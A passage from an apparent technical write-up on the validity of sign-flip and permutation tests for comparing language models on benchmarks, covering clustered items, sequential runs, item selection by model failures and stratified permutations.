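The 2.9 percent depends on the benchmark having exactly 100 items of each kind. Suppose instead that its makers draw 200 items at random from a large pool that is half easy and half hard. Some benchmarks will then have, for example, 110 easy items and 90 hard ones, which favours A, and others will favour B. The number of easy items has a variance of 50, and each easy item that replaces a hard one raises A's expected total by 0.6, so the random selection of items adds $0.36 \times 50 = 18$ to the variance of the sum. The noise in the answers adds $200 \times 0.37 = 74$. The total is 92, exactly the variance of the flipped sums, $200 \times 0.46$.

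This holds generally for independent draws from one population. The variance per item is $E[D^2]$ for the flipped sum and $\mathrm{Var}(D)$ for the real sum, and the two are equal when the mean of $D$ is zero. Ritzwoller and colleagues conclude that the rejection rate tends to the nominal level as the number of items grows, for any score with a finite variance, symmetric or not. They also show that, for normally distributed differences and small true leads, the test's power in large samples equals that of the best test available to someone who knows the variance.

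The right reference distribution for the same scores on the same 200 items therefore depends on how the items were chosen and what the evaluator wants to generalize to. If the evaluator wants to generalize to the pool and the items are a random sample of it, the variance should include the variation from sampling items, and the ordinary sign-flip test accounts for it correctly. If the makers fixed the mix of easy and hard items in advance, the mix cannot vary, but the test still allows for that variation. A benchmark that fills a quota for each stratum at random falls between a fully random sample and a fully fixed list. Differences between strata then do not contribute to the true variance, but differences among items within a stratum do.

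### Few items and graded scores

A larger variance protects against false rejections only when there are enough items for the normal approximation to be accurate. For experiments that assign treatments by coin toss within pairs, Sudijono and colleagues prove McNemar's test valid without that approximation. They show that under the average null the real sum behaves like a random walk, a running total of fair $\pm 1$ steps. The flipped sum is also a random walk, with at least as many steps, and the two step counts are both even or both odd. The longer walk is at least as likely to end beyond any positive threshold, so the p-value is valid for any number of pairs. A benchmark with a fixed item list has no such coin toss, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

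Graded scores can make the test reject a true null too often even when the flips have the larger variance. An example by Sudijono and colleagues can be adapted to a benchmark of six items. On four of them, the models always differ by one point, and each is equally likely to win. On the fifth, A always wins by half a point, and on the sixth, B always does. The averages are equal. The real sum has a variance of 4 and the flipped sum a variance of 4.5, so the large-sample argument predicts a conservative test. But with probability 1/16, A wins all of the first four items and the sum is 4. Only 3 of the 64 sign patterns give a sum of 4 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.047. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level therefore rejects the true null of equal averages 6.25 percent of the time.

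Skewed scores distort the test's results much more, as in the earlier example where A wins by 0.1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses by 0.9. A might write slightly better summaries than B but occasionally return an empty page. In the 35 percent of ten-item benchmarks without such a failure, the test returns a p-value of 0.002. The test only flips the signs of the differences in the sample, and these samples contain none of the large losses that cancel A's small wins on average.

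Nearly all the false rejections favour A. If A fails on one item in ten, the sum is zero and the p-value is 1. The test rejects in favour of B only if A fails at least six times, which happens in about one in 7,000 benchmarks. If A's failure rate is 11 percent instead of 10, B is the better model on average, but the test still rejects in favour of A in 31 percent of ten-item benchmarks.

As the number of items grows, the false rejection rate at the 5 percent level slowly approaches 5 percent, falling from 35 percent with 10 items to 19 percent with 30 and 7 percent with 100. The rate is too high with few items because the sum of a few very skewed differences is not close to normal, and the flips, which are symmetric by construction, cannot reproduce its shape. The variances are not the cause, since the differences are independent draws with mean zero and so $E[D^2]$ and $\mathrm{Var}(D)$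 both equal 0.09.

### Dividing by a standard error within strata

Where the number of items is large and the quotas are fixed, a different test statistic removes the conservatism that comes from differences between strata. Let stratum $h$ contain $n_h$ items with mean difference $\bar D_h$, and let $w_h$ be its weight in the benchmark's overall score. The studentized statistic is

$$T = \frac{\left|\sum_h w_h \bar D_h\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_h w_h^2 S_h^2 / n_h}}, \qquad S_h^2 = \frac{1}{n_h - 1}\sum_{i \in h} (D_i - \bar D_h)^2 .$$

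With $w_h = n_h/n$, the numerator is the ordinary gap between the two models, and the denominator is its standard error when the number of items in each stratum is fixed. The evaluator recomputes both for every sign pattern.

The test is exact for the item-level null with any number of items, because Hoeffding's proof holds for any statistic computed by the same formula on the real and the flipped data. Small strata can produce a variance of zero, in which case we can set $T$ to zero if the gap is zero and to infinity otherwise, for both real and flipped data.

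For the average null, the proof relies on large samples. In the real data, $S_h^2$ converges to the variance of the differences within the stratum, which is 0.33 for the easy items and 0.41 for the hard ones in the 200-item example. Dividing the real gap by the resulting standard error, 4.3 percentage points, gives an approximately standard normal variable. In the flipped data, every stratum has a mean near zero, so $S_h^2$ converges to $E[D_i^2]$ instead, which is 0.42 for the easy items and 0.50 for the hard ones. The flipped gap has a larger standard deviation, 4.8 points, but its denominator is also about 4.8 points, so the ratio is again approximately standard normal. The real and flipped statistics therefore have the same limiting distribution, and the rejection rate tends to 5 percent. For randomization tests in general, Ritzwoller and colleagues recommend choosing a statistic whose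 large-sample distribution under the null does not depend on unknown features of the data.

Studentizing increases power only modestly in this example. Suppose A improves from 20 to 40 percent on the hard items and so leads by 10 points overall. The normal approximation gives a power of 55 percent for the ordinary sign-flip test and 60 percent for the studentized one.

The two tests can disagree on small benchmarks as well. In the ten-item example with six easy and four hard items, the gap is 0.6, the standard error is 0.2, and $T$ is 3. The test based on $T$ gives a p-value of 0.039, while the test based on the plain gap gives 0.070. Ten items are too few to trust either test's large-sample behaviour.

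Studentizing fails to help in three situations.

If the evaluator divides every flipped gap by the standard error of the real data, the p-value is the same as in the plain sign-flip test, because the denominator is constant. With only one stratum, the p-value is also the same if the standard error is recomputed after each flip. Flipping signs leaves $\sum_i D_i^2$ unchanged, so the absolute value of the ordinary paired t statistic increases with $|\bar D|$ and ranks the sign patterns in the same order.

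Studentizing doesn't fix the problem with small samples of skewed scores either. If the evaluator splits the ten graded items from the empty-page example into two strata of five, and all ten differences are $+0.1$, the p-value is still 0.002.

The correction removes only the interaction between strata. On a fixed item list, the expected difference $\mu_i$ usually varies within a stratum too, because the gap between the models can differ between two algebra problems labelled "hard". $S_h^2$ includes that variation as noise, so the test remains conservative. According to Ritzwoller and colleagues, randomization tests of the average null generally have this problem in fixed populations, because the limiting distribution involves differences between individual effects that an experiment cannot estimate. With language models, unlike field plots, an evaluator can avoid the problem by running both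 models several times on each item, with fresh random sampling, and treating every item as its own stratum. The repeated runs show how much of the variation is noise in the answers and how much is a stable difference between items.

Wu and Ding prove the corresponding result for experiments that assign units to treatments at random instead of pairing them. With a suitable studentized statistic, the test is exact for the item-level null and, in large samples, conservative for the average null. They also simulate its behavior in small samples. Without studentizing, a test in their unpaired setting can reject too often however large the experiment is, whereas the paired test with a fixed item list can err only by rejecting too rarely as the number of items grows.

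### The same problem in matched-pair trials

Researchers who run randomized trials often pair similar people, then toss a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the treatment. *Inference in Experiments With Matched Pairs* (Bai, Romano and Shaikh, 2022) analyzes how the usual tests behave when researchers draw people at random and then pair them by characteristics such as age or income. Ritzwoller and colleagues use that work as the basis for their account of sign flips under the average null.

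Write $Z$ for a person's characteristics, $\delta(Z)$ for the average effect of the treatment on people with those characteristics, and $v$ for the variance that remains among similar people, added up over the treated and untreated outcomes. When the average effect is zero, the real and the flipped variances per pair are

$$V = v + \tfrac12 E[\delta(Z)^2], \qquad \tau^2 = v + E[\delta(Z)^2].$$

The flips overstate the variance by half the interaction, because a trial with $n$ pairs contains $2n$ independently drawn people. Variation in the effect averages out over all $2n$ draws, but the variance under the flips corresponds to only $n$. With the figures from the benchmark example, $v = 0.37$ and $E[\delta^2] = 0.09$, a nominal 5 percent test rejects about 3.9 percent of the time. The rate is 5 percent for randomly drawn benchmark items, where the whole interaction is real sampling variation,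 and 2.9 percent for fixed quotas, where none of it is.

Bai and colleagues prove that the paired t test has the same defect and is strictly conservative unless the average effect is the same for people with different characteristics. In their simulations, the standard tests sometimes had rejection rates far below the nominal level, which greatly reduced their power. Correcting the standard error is difficult because each pair provides only one treated and one untreated outcome, so we cannot separate noise from a real difference in effect using a single pair. They solve this by also matching pairs with other pairs that have similar characteristics. A sign-flip test that uses the corrected standard error reaches the nominal level in large samples and stays exact for the stronger null. They warn that a sign-flip test using other statistics may be as conservative as the paired t test. In a benchmark,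 strata serve the same purpose as the pairs of pairs in a trial, since they provide several comparable items from which to estimate the noise.

Trials and observational studies that pair people face a further difficulty, because the two people are never identical and the mismatch can bias the comparison. *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?* (2026) gives conditions under which this bias becomes negligible in large samples, for sign-flip tests based on the difference in means. Benchmarks avoid the problem because two models that answer the same question are matched exactly.

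### Fisher against Neyman

The disagreement over which null to test dates from 1935, the year Fisher introduced the sign-flip test in *The Design of Experiments*. That year, Jerzy Neyman presented a paper on agricultural trials to the Royal Statistical Society, and Fisher opened the discussion. Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014) reconstruct the exchange and check the algebra in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*.

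Neyman wanted to know whether two crop varieties would have the same average yield over a whole field. For that purpose, he said, it was "immaterial whether any two varieties react a little differently" to local differences in the soil. Fisher's standard F test compares the variation between treatments with the residual variation. Neyman concluded that it was a valid test of equal average yields for randomized blocks, in which every treatment appears once in each block of land. For Latin squares, in which every treatment appears once in each row and column of a grid, he thought it might indicate differences that did not exist.

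Fisher replied that Neyman had misunderstood the purpose of the test, which was to address the hypothesis that the treatments made no difference on any plot. He allowed that Neyman's question might be the more important one, adding "I am not going to argue that point". He also remarked, correctly, that one of Neyman's equations contained an error.

Sabbaghi and Rubin found that Neyman had left out the interaction between blocks and treatments. In a small example, one treatment's average is 1.5 higher than the other's in one block and 1.5 lower in the other block. The expected residual variation is then 215.875 and the expected variation between treatments is 213.625, although Neyman's formulas make them equal. With two treatments, a randomized block is a matched pair, and the missing term is the counterpart of $\sum_i \mu_i^2$. By Neyman's criterion, the test for blocks is conservative, while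 the test for Latin squares can reject either too rarely or too often. Sabbaghi and Rubin also show that this criterion is too crude, because expected variances do not determine how often a test rejects. In one of their Latin squares, the two expectations are equal, yet the F test at the 5 percent level never rejects.

Later statisticians disagreed about which hypothesis was worth testing. In 1952 Oscar Kempthorne thought that Fisher's suited basic research, where finding that a treatment works on some plots but not others is a discovery, and that Neyman's suited technological trials, which answer a specific question about a particular batch of material. David Cox objected in 1958 that if effects vary substantially, their average may not be much use, and the experimenter should find out why they vary before generalizing the result. Sabbaghi and Rubin agree with Cox on this, though they credit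 Neyman with asking how Fisher's test behaves when effects vary.

Most benchmark comparisons are technological trials in Kempthorne's sense. Someone wants the model that will do better on their workload, so the average null is the relevant one, with items weighted to match that workload. Fisher's hypothesis fits a different task, such as checking whether two providers that claim to serve the same model really do. In that case, any difference on any item matters, and it is plausible that there is no difference at all.

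Cox's objection still applies to the average. In the example with 100 easy and 100 hard items, the two models tie. With 150 easy items and 50 hard ones, A would lead by 15 points, even with no change in either model. A valid test of the average null compares the models on one particular mix of items, so an evaluator who expects a different mix also needs the results for each stratum.

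## Proofs: shared sources, item order and item selection

The variance calculations for the average null assumed that results are independent across items and that nobody used the models' scores to choose the items. Real benchmarks can violate both assumptions. Several questions may concern one passage, an agent may work through its tasks in sequence, and some benchmark builders keep only the questions that a particular model got wrong. A test that swaps the two models' results separately on each item may then reject far too many true nulls, although other sets of swaps often remain valid.

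### Correlated differences within a passage

Consider a benchmark with many passages, drawn at random, and $m$ questions on each. Suppose that the average null is true, that every paired difference has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that two differences on the same passage have correlation $\rho$. Different passages are independent. A's total lead on one passage then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_i\Big) = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

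The term with $\rho$ comes from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different questions, each of which adds a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$. Separate sign flips remove this term on average, because the product of two independent signs averages zero. The flipped lead on a passage therefore has an expected variance of $m\sigma^2$, and the variance of the real lead is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as large. Miller gives a clustered standard error for comparing two models that estimates the missing term by adding up the products of differences on the same passage.

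With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The test rejects when the lead exceeds 1.96 flipped standard deviations, which is only $1.96/\sqrt{2.2} = 1.32$ real ones. With many passages, the lead goes beyond that threshold about 19 percent of the time, although the nominal level is 5 percent. Other cases follow from the same formula:

| Questions per passage | False rejections, $\rho = 0.1$ | False rejections, $\rho = 0.3$ |
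|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 9% |
| 5 | 10% | 19% |
| 16 | 22% | 40% |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage, and Miller measured a clustered standard error for a single model's score that was three times the unclustered one. Adding passages does not lower these rates, because the real variance and the variance under flipping grow together. If passages have different numbers of questions, $\sum_c m_c^2/n$ replaces $m$ in the formula, so a few passages with many questions can raise the factor considerably.

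### Where the correlation comes from

Two models can both score lower on the same passages even when their paired differences are uncorrelated. Suppose both models answer questions correctly with probability 0.9 on easy passages and 0.3 on hard ones, and generate every answer independently. Each model's scores cluster strongly by passage, but flipping the sign of each question's difference separately still gives an exact test. The same is true for any independently answered items that are equally hard for both models.

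Score differences on questions that share a passage are correlated when the gap between the models varies by passage, even if the models are equal on average. Suppose A solves 71 percent of the questions on half of the passages in a large pool and B solves 29 percent, with the rates reversed on the other half. For two questions on one passage, the covariance of the differences is $0.42^2 = 0.176$. Each difference has variance $0.71^2 + 0.29^2 = 0.588$, so the correlation is 0.30. This interaction is large, since the models differ by 42 points on every passage. With rates of 60 and 40 percent, the correlation falls to 0.08, and the false rejection rate with five questions per passage falls to 9 percent.

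These rates apply if the evaluator draws passages at random and wants to generalize to the pool, as Miller assumes. If the list of passages is fixed, with exactly half of each kind, the same gaps recur in every run and cancel out, so the real variance per question is $0.588 - 0.176 = 0.412$. This is less than the flipped variance of 0.588, and the test with the 71 and 29 percent rates rejects 1.9 percent of the time.

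A fixed list of questions does not protect the test when one random event affects several answers. If a model answers all five questions about a passage in a single response, one misreading can spoil all five answers. The score differences between two copies of the same model are then correlated across those questions, because sometimes only one copy misreads the passage. The copies' results are therefore interchangeable only when all five answers are swapped together.

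### Flipping whole clusters

To fix this, the test gives all items in a cluster the same sign. With $C$ clusters there are $2^C$ sign patterns, and they form a group, so Hoeffding's proof still applies. The randomization hypothesis now requires only that the joint distribution of the scores stays the same when the two models' scores are swapped on every item in any chosen set of clusters, so items within a cluster can depend on each other in any way.

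A test that flips whole clusters is exact whenever a test that flips items separately is, because every pattern of whole-cluster flips is also one of the $2^n$ patterns of separate flips. An evaluator who clusters unnecessarily therefore loses power, but the test remains valid.

To test the average null, the cluster flips require A's lead on a randomly drawn cluster to be symmetric about zero, which equal averages don't guarantee. The lead is symmetric in the example with 71 and 29 percent, because the two kinds of passage mirror each other. But suppose A wins by one question on 80 percent of passages and loses by four on the rest. The expected lead is zero, yet A wins every passage in 11 percent of benchmarks with ten passages, and the p-value is then $2/1024$. A mean of zero does imply symmetry when single right/wrong items are drawn at random, because the lead on each item can only be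 $-1$, $0$ or $1$, but the lead on a whole passage can take more values.

Clustering also makes the test more conservative when the passages are fixed. With the 71 and 29 percent rates on a fixed list of many passages, clustering raises the flipped variance per question from 0.588 to 1.29, while the real variance stays at 0.412. The false rejection rate drops from 1.9 percent to about 0.05 percent, and the test misses many real differences. An evaluator has no reason to cluster if they care only about the passages on the list and their models answered every question separately.

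### Few clusters

The smallest possible two-sided p-value now depends on the number of clusters, not the number of items. It is

$$\frac{2}{2^C} = 2^{1-C}.$$

The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625 for five clusters and 0.031 for six. With five clusters, the test therefore cannot reject at the 5 percent level, however many items each cluster holds. With six, it rejects only if the same model leads in every cluster. If model A independently has a 90 percent chance of leading in each of the six, the power is $0.9^6$, or 53 percent.

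Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2017), in *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*, replace exact symmetry with a large-sample condition. They fix the number of clusters and let the number of observations in each grow. If the cluster estimates become independent and symmetric about the null value, the sign-flip test's rejection rate tends to the nominal level. Clusters may have different variances, and observations within a cluster may depend on each other as long as a central limit theorem holds.

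For two models, the natural estimate is A's average lead in each cluster. The theorem then covers skewed scores, because averages over many items are close to normal even when differences on single items are not. It does not cover models with stable strengths on different clusters, unless those strengths are symmetric random draws. If A is ahead on some fixed passages and behind on others, the averages for those passages do not centre on zero, however many questions each passage has. The theorem also requires that no cluster be negligibly small, a condition stated in *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test*, a 2025 follow-up.

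In their 2016 draft, Canay and colleagues simulated 8 and 16 normally distributed clusters. Half had a standard deviation of 1, and the other half had one that ranged from 0.1 to 5. The sign-flip test, with a random draw to settle ties at the threshold, rejected 5 percent of true nulls throughout. The t test on the cluster estimates sometimes rejected far fewer. With eight clusters and very unequal variances, the sign-flip test had more power than the t test against small effects and slightly less against large ones. Without the random draw, the sign-flip test with eight clusters can reject at most $12/256$, or 4.7 percent, of true nulls, unless the clusters' leads happen to produce ties.

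The main alternative is a clustered standard error with a normal threshold, as Miller suggests. In *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021) report the conventional view that this method needs at least forty clusters. For the sign-flip test, they offer merging clusters as one remedy when the data within a cluster cannot identify the quantity of interest, for example because a variable is constant there. A paired benchmark comparison does not need this remedy, because the evaluator can compute A's lead in any cluster. Each cluster lost to merging would also double the smallest possible p-value.

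Some evaluators first fit a regression, say to adjust for prompt length, and then flip the signs of all residuals in a cluster together. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) shows that this version requires the clusters to be similar when there are few of them. A plain comparison of paired scores does not have this requirement because it involves no fitted regression.

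### The fourteen families of FDE-Bench

FDE-Bench has 136 software-deployment tasks in 14 families, which range from three tasks on log pipelines to 18 on writing configuration files for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Variants within a family share workspace structure, so Ding and colleagues flip the model labels for whole families at a time. They state that this assumes the labels are exchangeable at the family level.

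Gemini 3.6 Flash resolved 102 tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite resolved 72. Of the 16,384 sign patterns, 24 give a gap of at least 30 tasks in either direction, so the p-value is $24/16{,}384$, or 0.0015. Claude Sonnet 5 resolved 99 tasks. In its comparison with Gemini 3.6 Flash, 9,728 patterns give a gap of at least three tasks in either direction, so the p-value is 0.59.

The count of 24 also implies that Flash-Lite was ahead in at least one family. By symmetry, 12 of the 24 patterns give Gemini 3.6 Flash a lead of 30 or more. If Flash-Lite had not been ahead in any family, only flips of tied families could preserve the lead. The number of such patterns would then be a power of two, and 12 is not a power of two.

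The unequal family sizes matter if tasks are flipped separately. The average family has 9.7 tasks, but $\sum_c m_c^2/n$ is 11.6. A correlation of only 0.1 between differences in the same family would double the variance of the lead. By the normal approximation, flipping tasks separately would then reject a true average null about 17 percent of the time.

Families of three to 18 tasks are too small for the large-sample theorem of Canay and colleagues, so the p-value of 0.0015 depends on the symmetry assumption itself. That assumption holds if the two models are interchangeable on every task. It is harder to defend for the average null, because the benchmark's makers defined the families as types of work instead of drawing them at random from a larger set. If we treat the families as fixed, the family-level test tends to be conservative, as with fixed passages. The p-value of 0.0015 is then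 strong evidence of a difference, while the p-value of 0.59 may partly reflect low power.

### Items answered in sequence

Running items in sequence can join many of them into one large cluster. Suppose an agent works through 20 tasks in a single context. It normally solves them all, but in one session out of ten it loses track halfway and fails the last ten. If an evaluator compares two copies of this agent, exactly one copy loses track with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The other copy then wins all ten discordant items, and flipping the labels separately for each item gives a p-value of $2/1024$. The test therefore produces a false positive in 18 percent of comparisons between identical agents.

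The two copies are interchangeable as whole sessions. But if we swap their scores on task 15 alone, one agent's record shows it solving one of the last ten tasks and failing the other nine, which neither copy could have produced. The test can therefore swap only entire sessions. With a single cluster, the smallest two-sided p-value is $2^{1-1} = 1$, so this test can't provide evidence of a difference from one session per model, however long the session is.

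Drift in the testing conditions can make a test reject the null even when the models are equally good. Suppose model A runs on 1,000 items, the grader then becomes stricter by five percentage points, and model B runs on the same items. If the models are equally good and 20 percent of items are discordant, a test that flips each item separately rejects the null about 94 percent of the time. Swapping whole sessions does not help if A always runs before the change and B always after it, because the effect of the change then cannot be separated from a difference between the models.

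Ding and colleagues ran some FDE-Bench episodes on a laptop and others on a large shared server, without keeping a complete record of which ran where. They warn that their timed checks are sensitive to host load, and they did not retain dated versions of the models. They ran 727 of the 952 episodes for an earlier version of the benchmark and the other 225 for the current one. Family-level flips account for what tasks in a family have in common, but not for a busy server that slowed one model's episodes across many families.

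### What a better run design restores

**Repeated sessions** give the evaluator more units to swap. With $K$ pairs of independent sessions, whole-session swaps produce $2^K$ patterns, so a two-sided test at the 5 percent level needs at least six pairs. If all the sessions use the same items under the same conditions, the evaluator can also reassign them without regard to pairs. Eight sessions, four per model, can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value is $2/70$, or about 0.029. Ritzwoller and colleagues open with the same count of 70, from Fisher's experiment in which a colleague had to sort eight cups of tea by whether the milk went in first. Pairing is safer if conditions change between pairs.

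**Interleaved runs** deal with drift that affects both models. The evaluator runs A and B back to back on each item, in separate contexts, and tosses a coin to decide which goes first. Under the null that it makes no difference which model takes which slot, flipping the sign of $D_i$ gives the result that the opposite toss would have produced. The coin tosses therefore make the test exact however the grader drifts. Fisher noted that Darwin's maize experiment lacked this random assignment. Interleaving doesn't help with an agent that carries notes from task to task, or with a fault on one provider's server, since both affect a single model's later results. Those cases still need repeated sessions, far enough apart that one fault doesn't affect several of them.

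If the grader remembers earlier answers, A's answer to one item may influence B's score on the next, which complicates the null hypothesis. Ritzwoller and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem in experiments, where one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. The randomization test stays exact for the stronger hypothesis that no outcome depends on any part of the assignment. Rejecting that hypothesis means that swapping the models changed some score, but the change may not reflect the difference in ability that the evaluator wanted to detect.

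**A random item order**, with a new order drawn for each session, stops hard items from always coming late, when a context is full or a server is overloaded. It does not make items separately swappable. In the example of the agent that loses track, the failing copy would lose ten random tasks instead of the last ten, and the p-value would still be $2/1024$. A random order does allow an exact check for order effects. To test the hypothesis that scores depend on neither an item's position nor the items before it, the evaluator can shuffle the recorded positions and count how often the relation between position and score is at least as strong as the one observed.

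Shuffling the items after the run does not change the sign-flip p-value, because the sum $\sum_i s_i D_i$ does not depend on the order of the rows in the data file. Shuffling also does not remove the influence the answers had on one another when the models gave them.

If only one long run exists, the evaluator can cut it into blocks of consecutive items and flip whole blocks. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe this method for time series, where the analyst has to choose the number of blocks. Ten blocks of 20 items would give a smallest p-value of 0.002. The method requires dependence to fade quickly enough that separate blocks are nearly independent, so an agent that loses track and never recovers violates this requirement. The expected lead must also be the same in every block. Even when both requirements are met, the test is approximate, because the last item of one block still affects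 the first item of the next.

### Items kept because a model failed them

Suppose models A and B each solve any item with probability one half. A benchmark builder runs both on 40 items and keeps only those that A failed, which leaves about 20. A scores zero on these items and B solves about ten, so all ten discordant items favour B. Flipping the model labels separately for each item gives a p-value of about 0.002, even though the models are equally good.

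The sign-flip test is invalid here because swapping the labels changes which items the builder would have kept. If A had solved one of the ten and B had failed it, that item would not be in the benchmark. The test therefore includes sign patterns that the selection rule could never have produced.

To state the condition in general, let $h(X)$ be whatever the analyst derives from the scores before testing, such as the list of kept items or the stratum of each item. The sign-flip test stays exact if

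$$h(gX) = h(X) \quad \text{for every swap pattern } g \text{ in the test}.$$

The proof takes one line. For any set of datasets $E$ and any value $h_0$ of the selection,

$$P(gX \in E,\ h(X) = h_0) = P(gX \in E,\ h(gX) = h_0) = P(X \in E,\ h(X) = h_0).$$

The first equality uses the condition and the second uses the null hypothesis. So $gX$ and $X$ have the same distribution among datasets with the observed selection, and Hoeffding's proof applies to those datasets.

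Selecting items by any function of $a_i + b_i$ keeps the test valid, because swapping the two models' scores leaves the sum unchanged. For example, a benchmark builder can drop the items that both models solved, which keeps those with $a_i + b_i \le 1$. Selecting on the absolute difference $|D_i|$ is also valid, because under the null all sign patterns are equally likely once the absolute differences are known. Canay and colleagues use this fact in their proof about the test's power. Selecting on item length, human ratings of difficulty or a third model's scores is valid too, since relabelling A and B does not change them.

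The test is not valid when difficulty strata are built from $a_i$ alone. Suppose two equally good models each solve half of 100 items independently, and the evaluator labels the items that A failed "hard" and gives them double weight. B can then win only on hard items and A only on the others, so B's wins count double. If the strata stay fixed while signs are flipped, the two-sided test rejects the true null about 60 percent of the time, always in favour of B. If the evaluator instead doubles the weight of items with $a_i + b_i \le 1$, every discordant item gets the same weight and the p-value equals that of the unweighted test.

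An evaluator can fix the faulty strata by rebuilding them after every swap. The stratification is then part of the test statistic, so the test is exact for the item-level null. The same approach works for item selection if the evaluator still has both models' scores on the discarded items, because the filter can be reapplied after every swap. It cannot be used when only the surviving items are published.

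### Counting only the swaps that lead to the same selection

When the selection depends on the labels, the evaluator can count only the swap patterns that would have led to the same selection. *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Freidling, Zhao and Gao, 2024) develops this idea for trials in which the first stage determines who takes part in the second. Its guarantee comes from the experimenter's random assignment, which a model comparison replaces with the symmetry under the item-level null.

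Suppose an evaluator tries two models on a pilot set and continues only if A is ahead. A wins four of five discordant items in the pilot and four of five afterwards. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of wins, 56 have at least eight wins for A, so an ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.055. But A trails in the pilot in half of the 1,024 patterns, which would have ended the comparison. All 56 patterns are among the other 512, so the corrected p-value is $56/512$, or 0.109. Discarding the pilot is also valid, but the last five discordant items alone give a p-value of 0.188. Freidling and colleagues expect their method to have more power than discarding the first stage, because it gives up only the information used for selection. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) reports simulations in which randomization tests that ignore a preceding test have distorted error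 rates.

If the benchmark keeps only items that A failed, the rule allows swaps only on ties. Swapping a discordant item would turn A's failure into a success, and the filter would have removed the item. Swapping ties changes nothing, so the p-value is 1, and the results on these items provide no evidence about which model is better.

Running A again restores exactness for the item-level null if the new answers are independent of the old ones, but it does not make the comparison of averages fair. In the earlier example, A solves 80 percent of algebra problems and 60 percent of geometry problems, B does the reverse, and the pool is half of each. Items that A failed are one third algebra and two thirds geometry. On a fresh run over these items, A would average 66.7 percent and B 73.3 percent, although the two are equal on the original pool. A valid test would tend to detect this gap on a large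 benchmark. The gap would be real for the filtered items, but only because the filter selects more geometry problems, where B does better.

### Benchmarks built against named models

Benchmark builders have documented such filters. ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contains examples that people wrote while trying to fool the language models BERT and RoBERTa. AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension test, contains questions that people wrote while trying to fool BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that both datasets were harder for all the models they tried, with signs that the targeted models' scores fell most. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from so few datasets.

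Phang and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy items automatically. It trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of the items, using an "adversary" model's internal representations of them, and deletes the items that most classifiers get right. It repeats this until few items are left to delete. They applied the filter to four datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, and tested all 18 on the remaining items.

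Stronger adversaries generally produced harder test sets. On MNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest of the 18, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45 percent. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and a model did much worse when it shared its original training with the adversary. Part of the change in ranking may be noise, since the scores were close together and near chance. Filtering also tended to keep items on which human annotators disagreed.

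Phang and colleagues trained the tested models separately from the copies used for filtering, so the harm did not come from reusing the same run. Related models tend to fail on the same items, so a filter that lowers one model's score also tends to lower its relatives' scores. Filtering with a third model is therefore only a partial safeguard. The sign-flip test remains exact for the item-level null, but if the third model is closely related to A, the filtered benchmark may rank A below a model that is equally good on the original pool.

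FDE-Bench uses a safer rule for removing tasks. Ding and colleagues drop a task only if it can't give a valid verdict for any model, for example because the reference solution no longer works, regardless of which models the removal would help. They kept one task whose instructions left out a step of the grading. Claude Sonnet 5 failed that task at the build stage, while the other six models got past that stage. Removing the task would have broken a tie at 95 tasks between DeepSeek V4 Pro, which failed it, and GPT-5.6 Terra, which solved it. Ding and colleagues report each model's score without the task but compare the models on the full set.

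## Proofs: restricting permutations within difficulty strata

Restricting label permutations to difficulty strata matters in an unpaired design, where the models answered different items and the test has to move labels from one item to another. This design arises, for example, when an evaluator divides an expensive set of tasks between the models to save money, or when an online service sends each request to only one of them. When both models answer every item, the restriction changes nothing, because each swap exchanges labels within a single item and therefore within one stratum.

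### Eight items, four for each model

Suppose A answers three easy items and one hard item, and B answers one easy item and three hard ones. Both models solve every easy item and fail every hard one, so A scores 3 out of 4 and B scores 1 out of 4. An unrestricted test includes all $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ ways of assigning four of the eight scores to A. A gets all four right answers in one assignment and exactly three in $\binom{4}{3}\binom{4}{1} = 16$. The one-sided p-value is therefore $17/70$, or 0.24.

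If labels are permuted only within strata, there are four ways to choose A's three easy items and four ways to choose its one hard item. A has three right answers and one wrong answer in all 16 combinations, so the p-value is 1. This is sensible because the models did equally well on each kind of item.

With eight items, the unrestricted test's p-value of 0.24 is not significant, but the problem grows with the number of items. Suppose two identical models each solve 90 percent of easy items and 30 percent of hard ones. A answers 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, and B answers 20 easy and 80 hard. A scores 78 percent on average and B scores 42 percent. If the results match these averages, the unrestricted test puts the 36-point gap more than five standard deviations from zero, with a p-value below one in a million. Within each stratum, the two models have the same accuracy, so the restricted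 test again gives a p-value of 1.

The restricted test also needs a suitable statistic. Model A keeps 80 easy items however the labels are shuffled within strata, so the shuffled gaps centre on 36 points instead of zero. A raw gap of 20 points in A's favour would mean that B did better than expected given its items. A two-sided test based on distance from zero would still be exact, but it would miss this result. Measuring distance from the centre of the shuffled gaps, or averaging the gaps within strata, avoids this problem.

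### Why shuffling within strata is exact

Write $S_i$ for the stratum of item $i$. Bugni, Canay and Shaikh (2017), in *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization*, define the restricted test by the permutations $g$ that satisfy

$$S_{g(i)} = S_i \quad \text{for every item } i.$$

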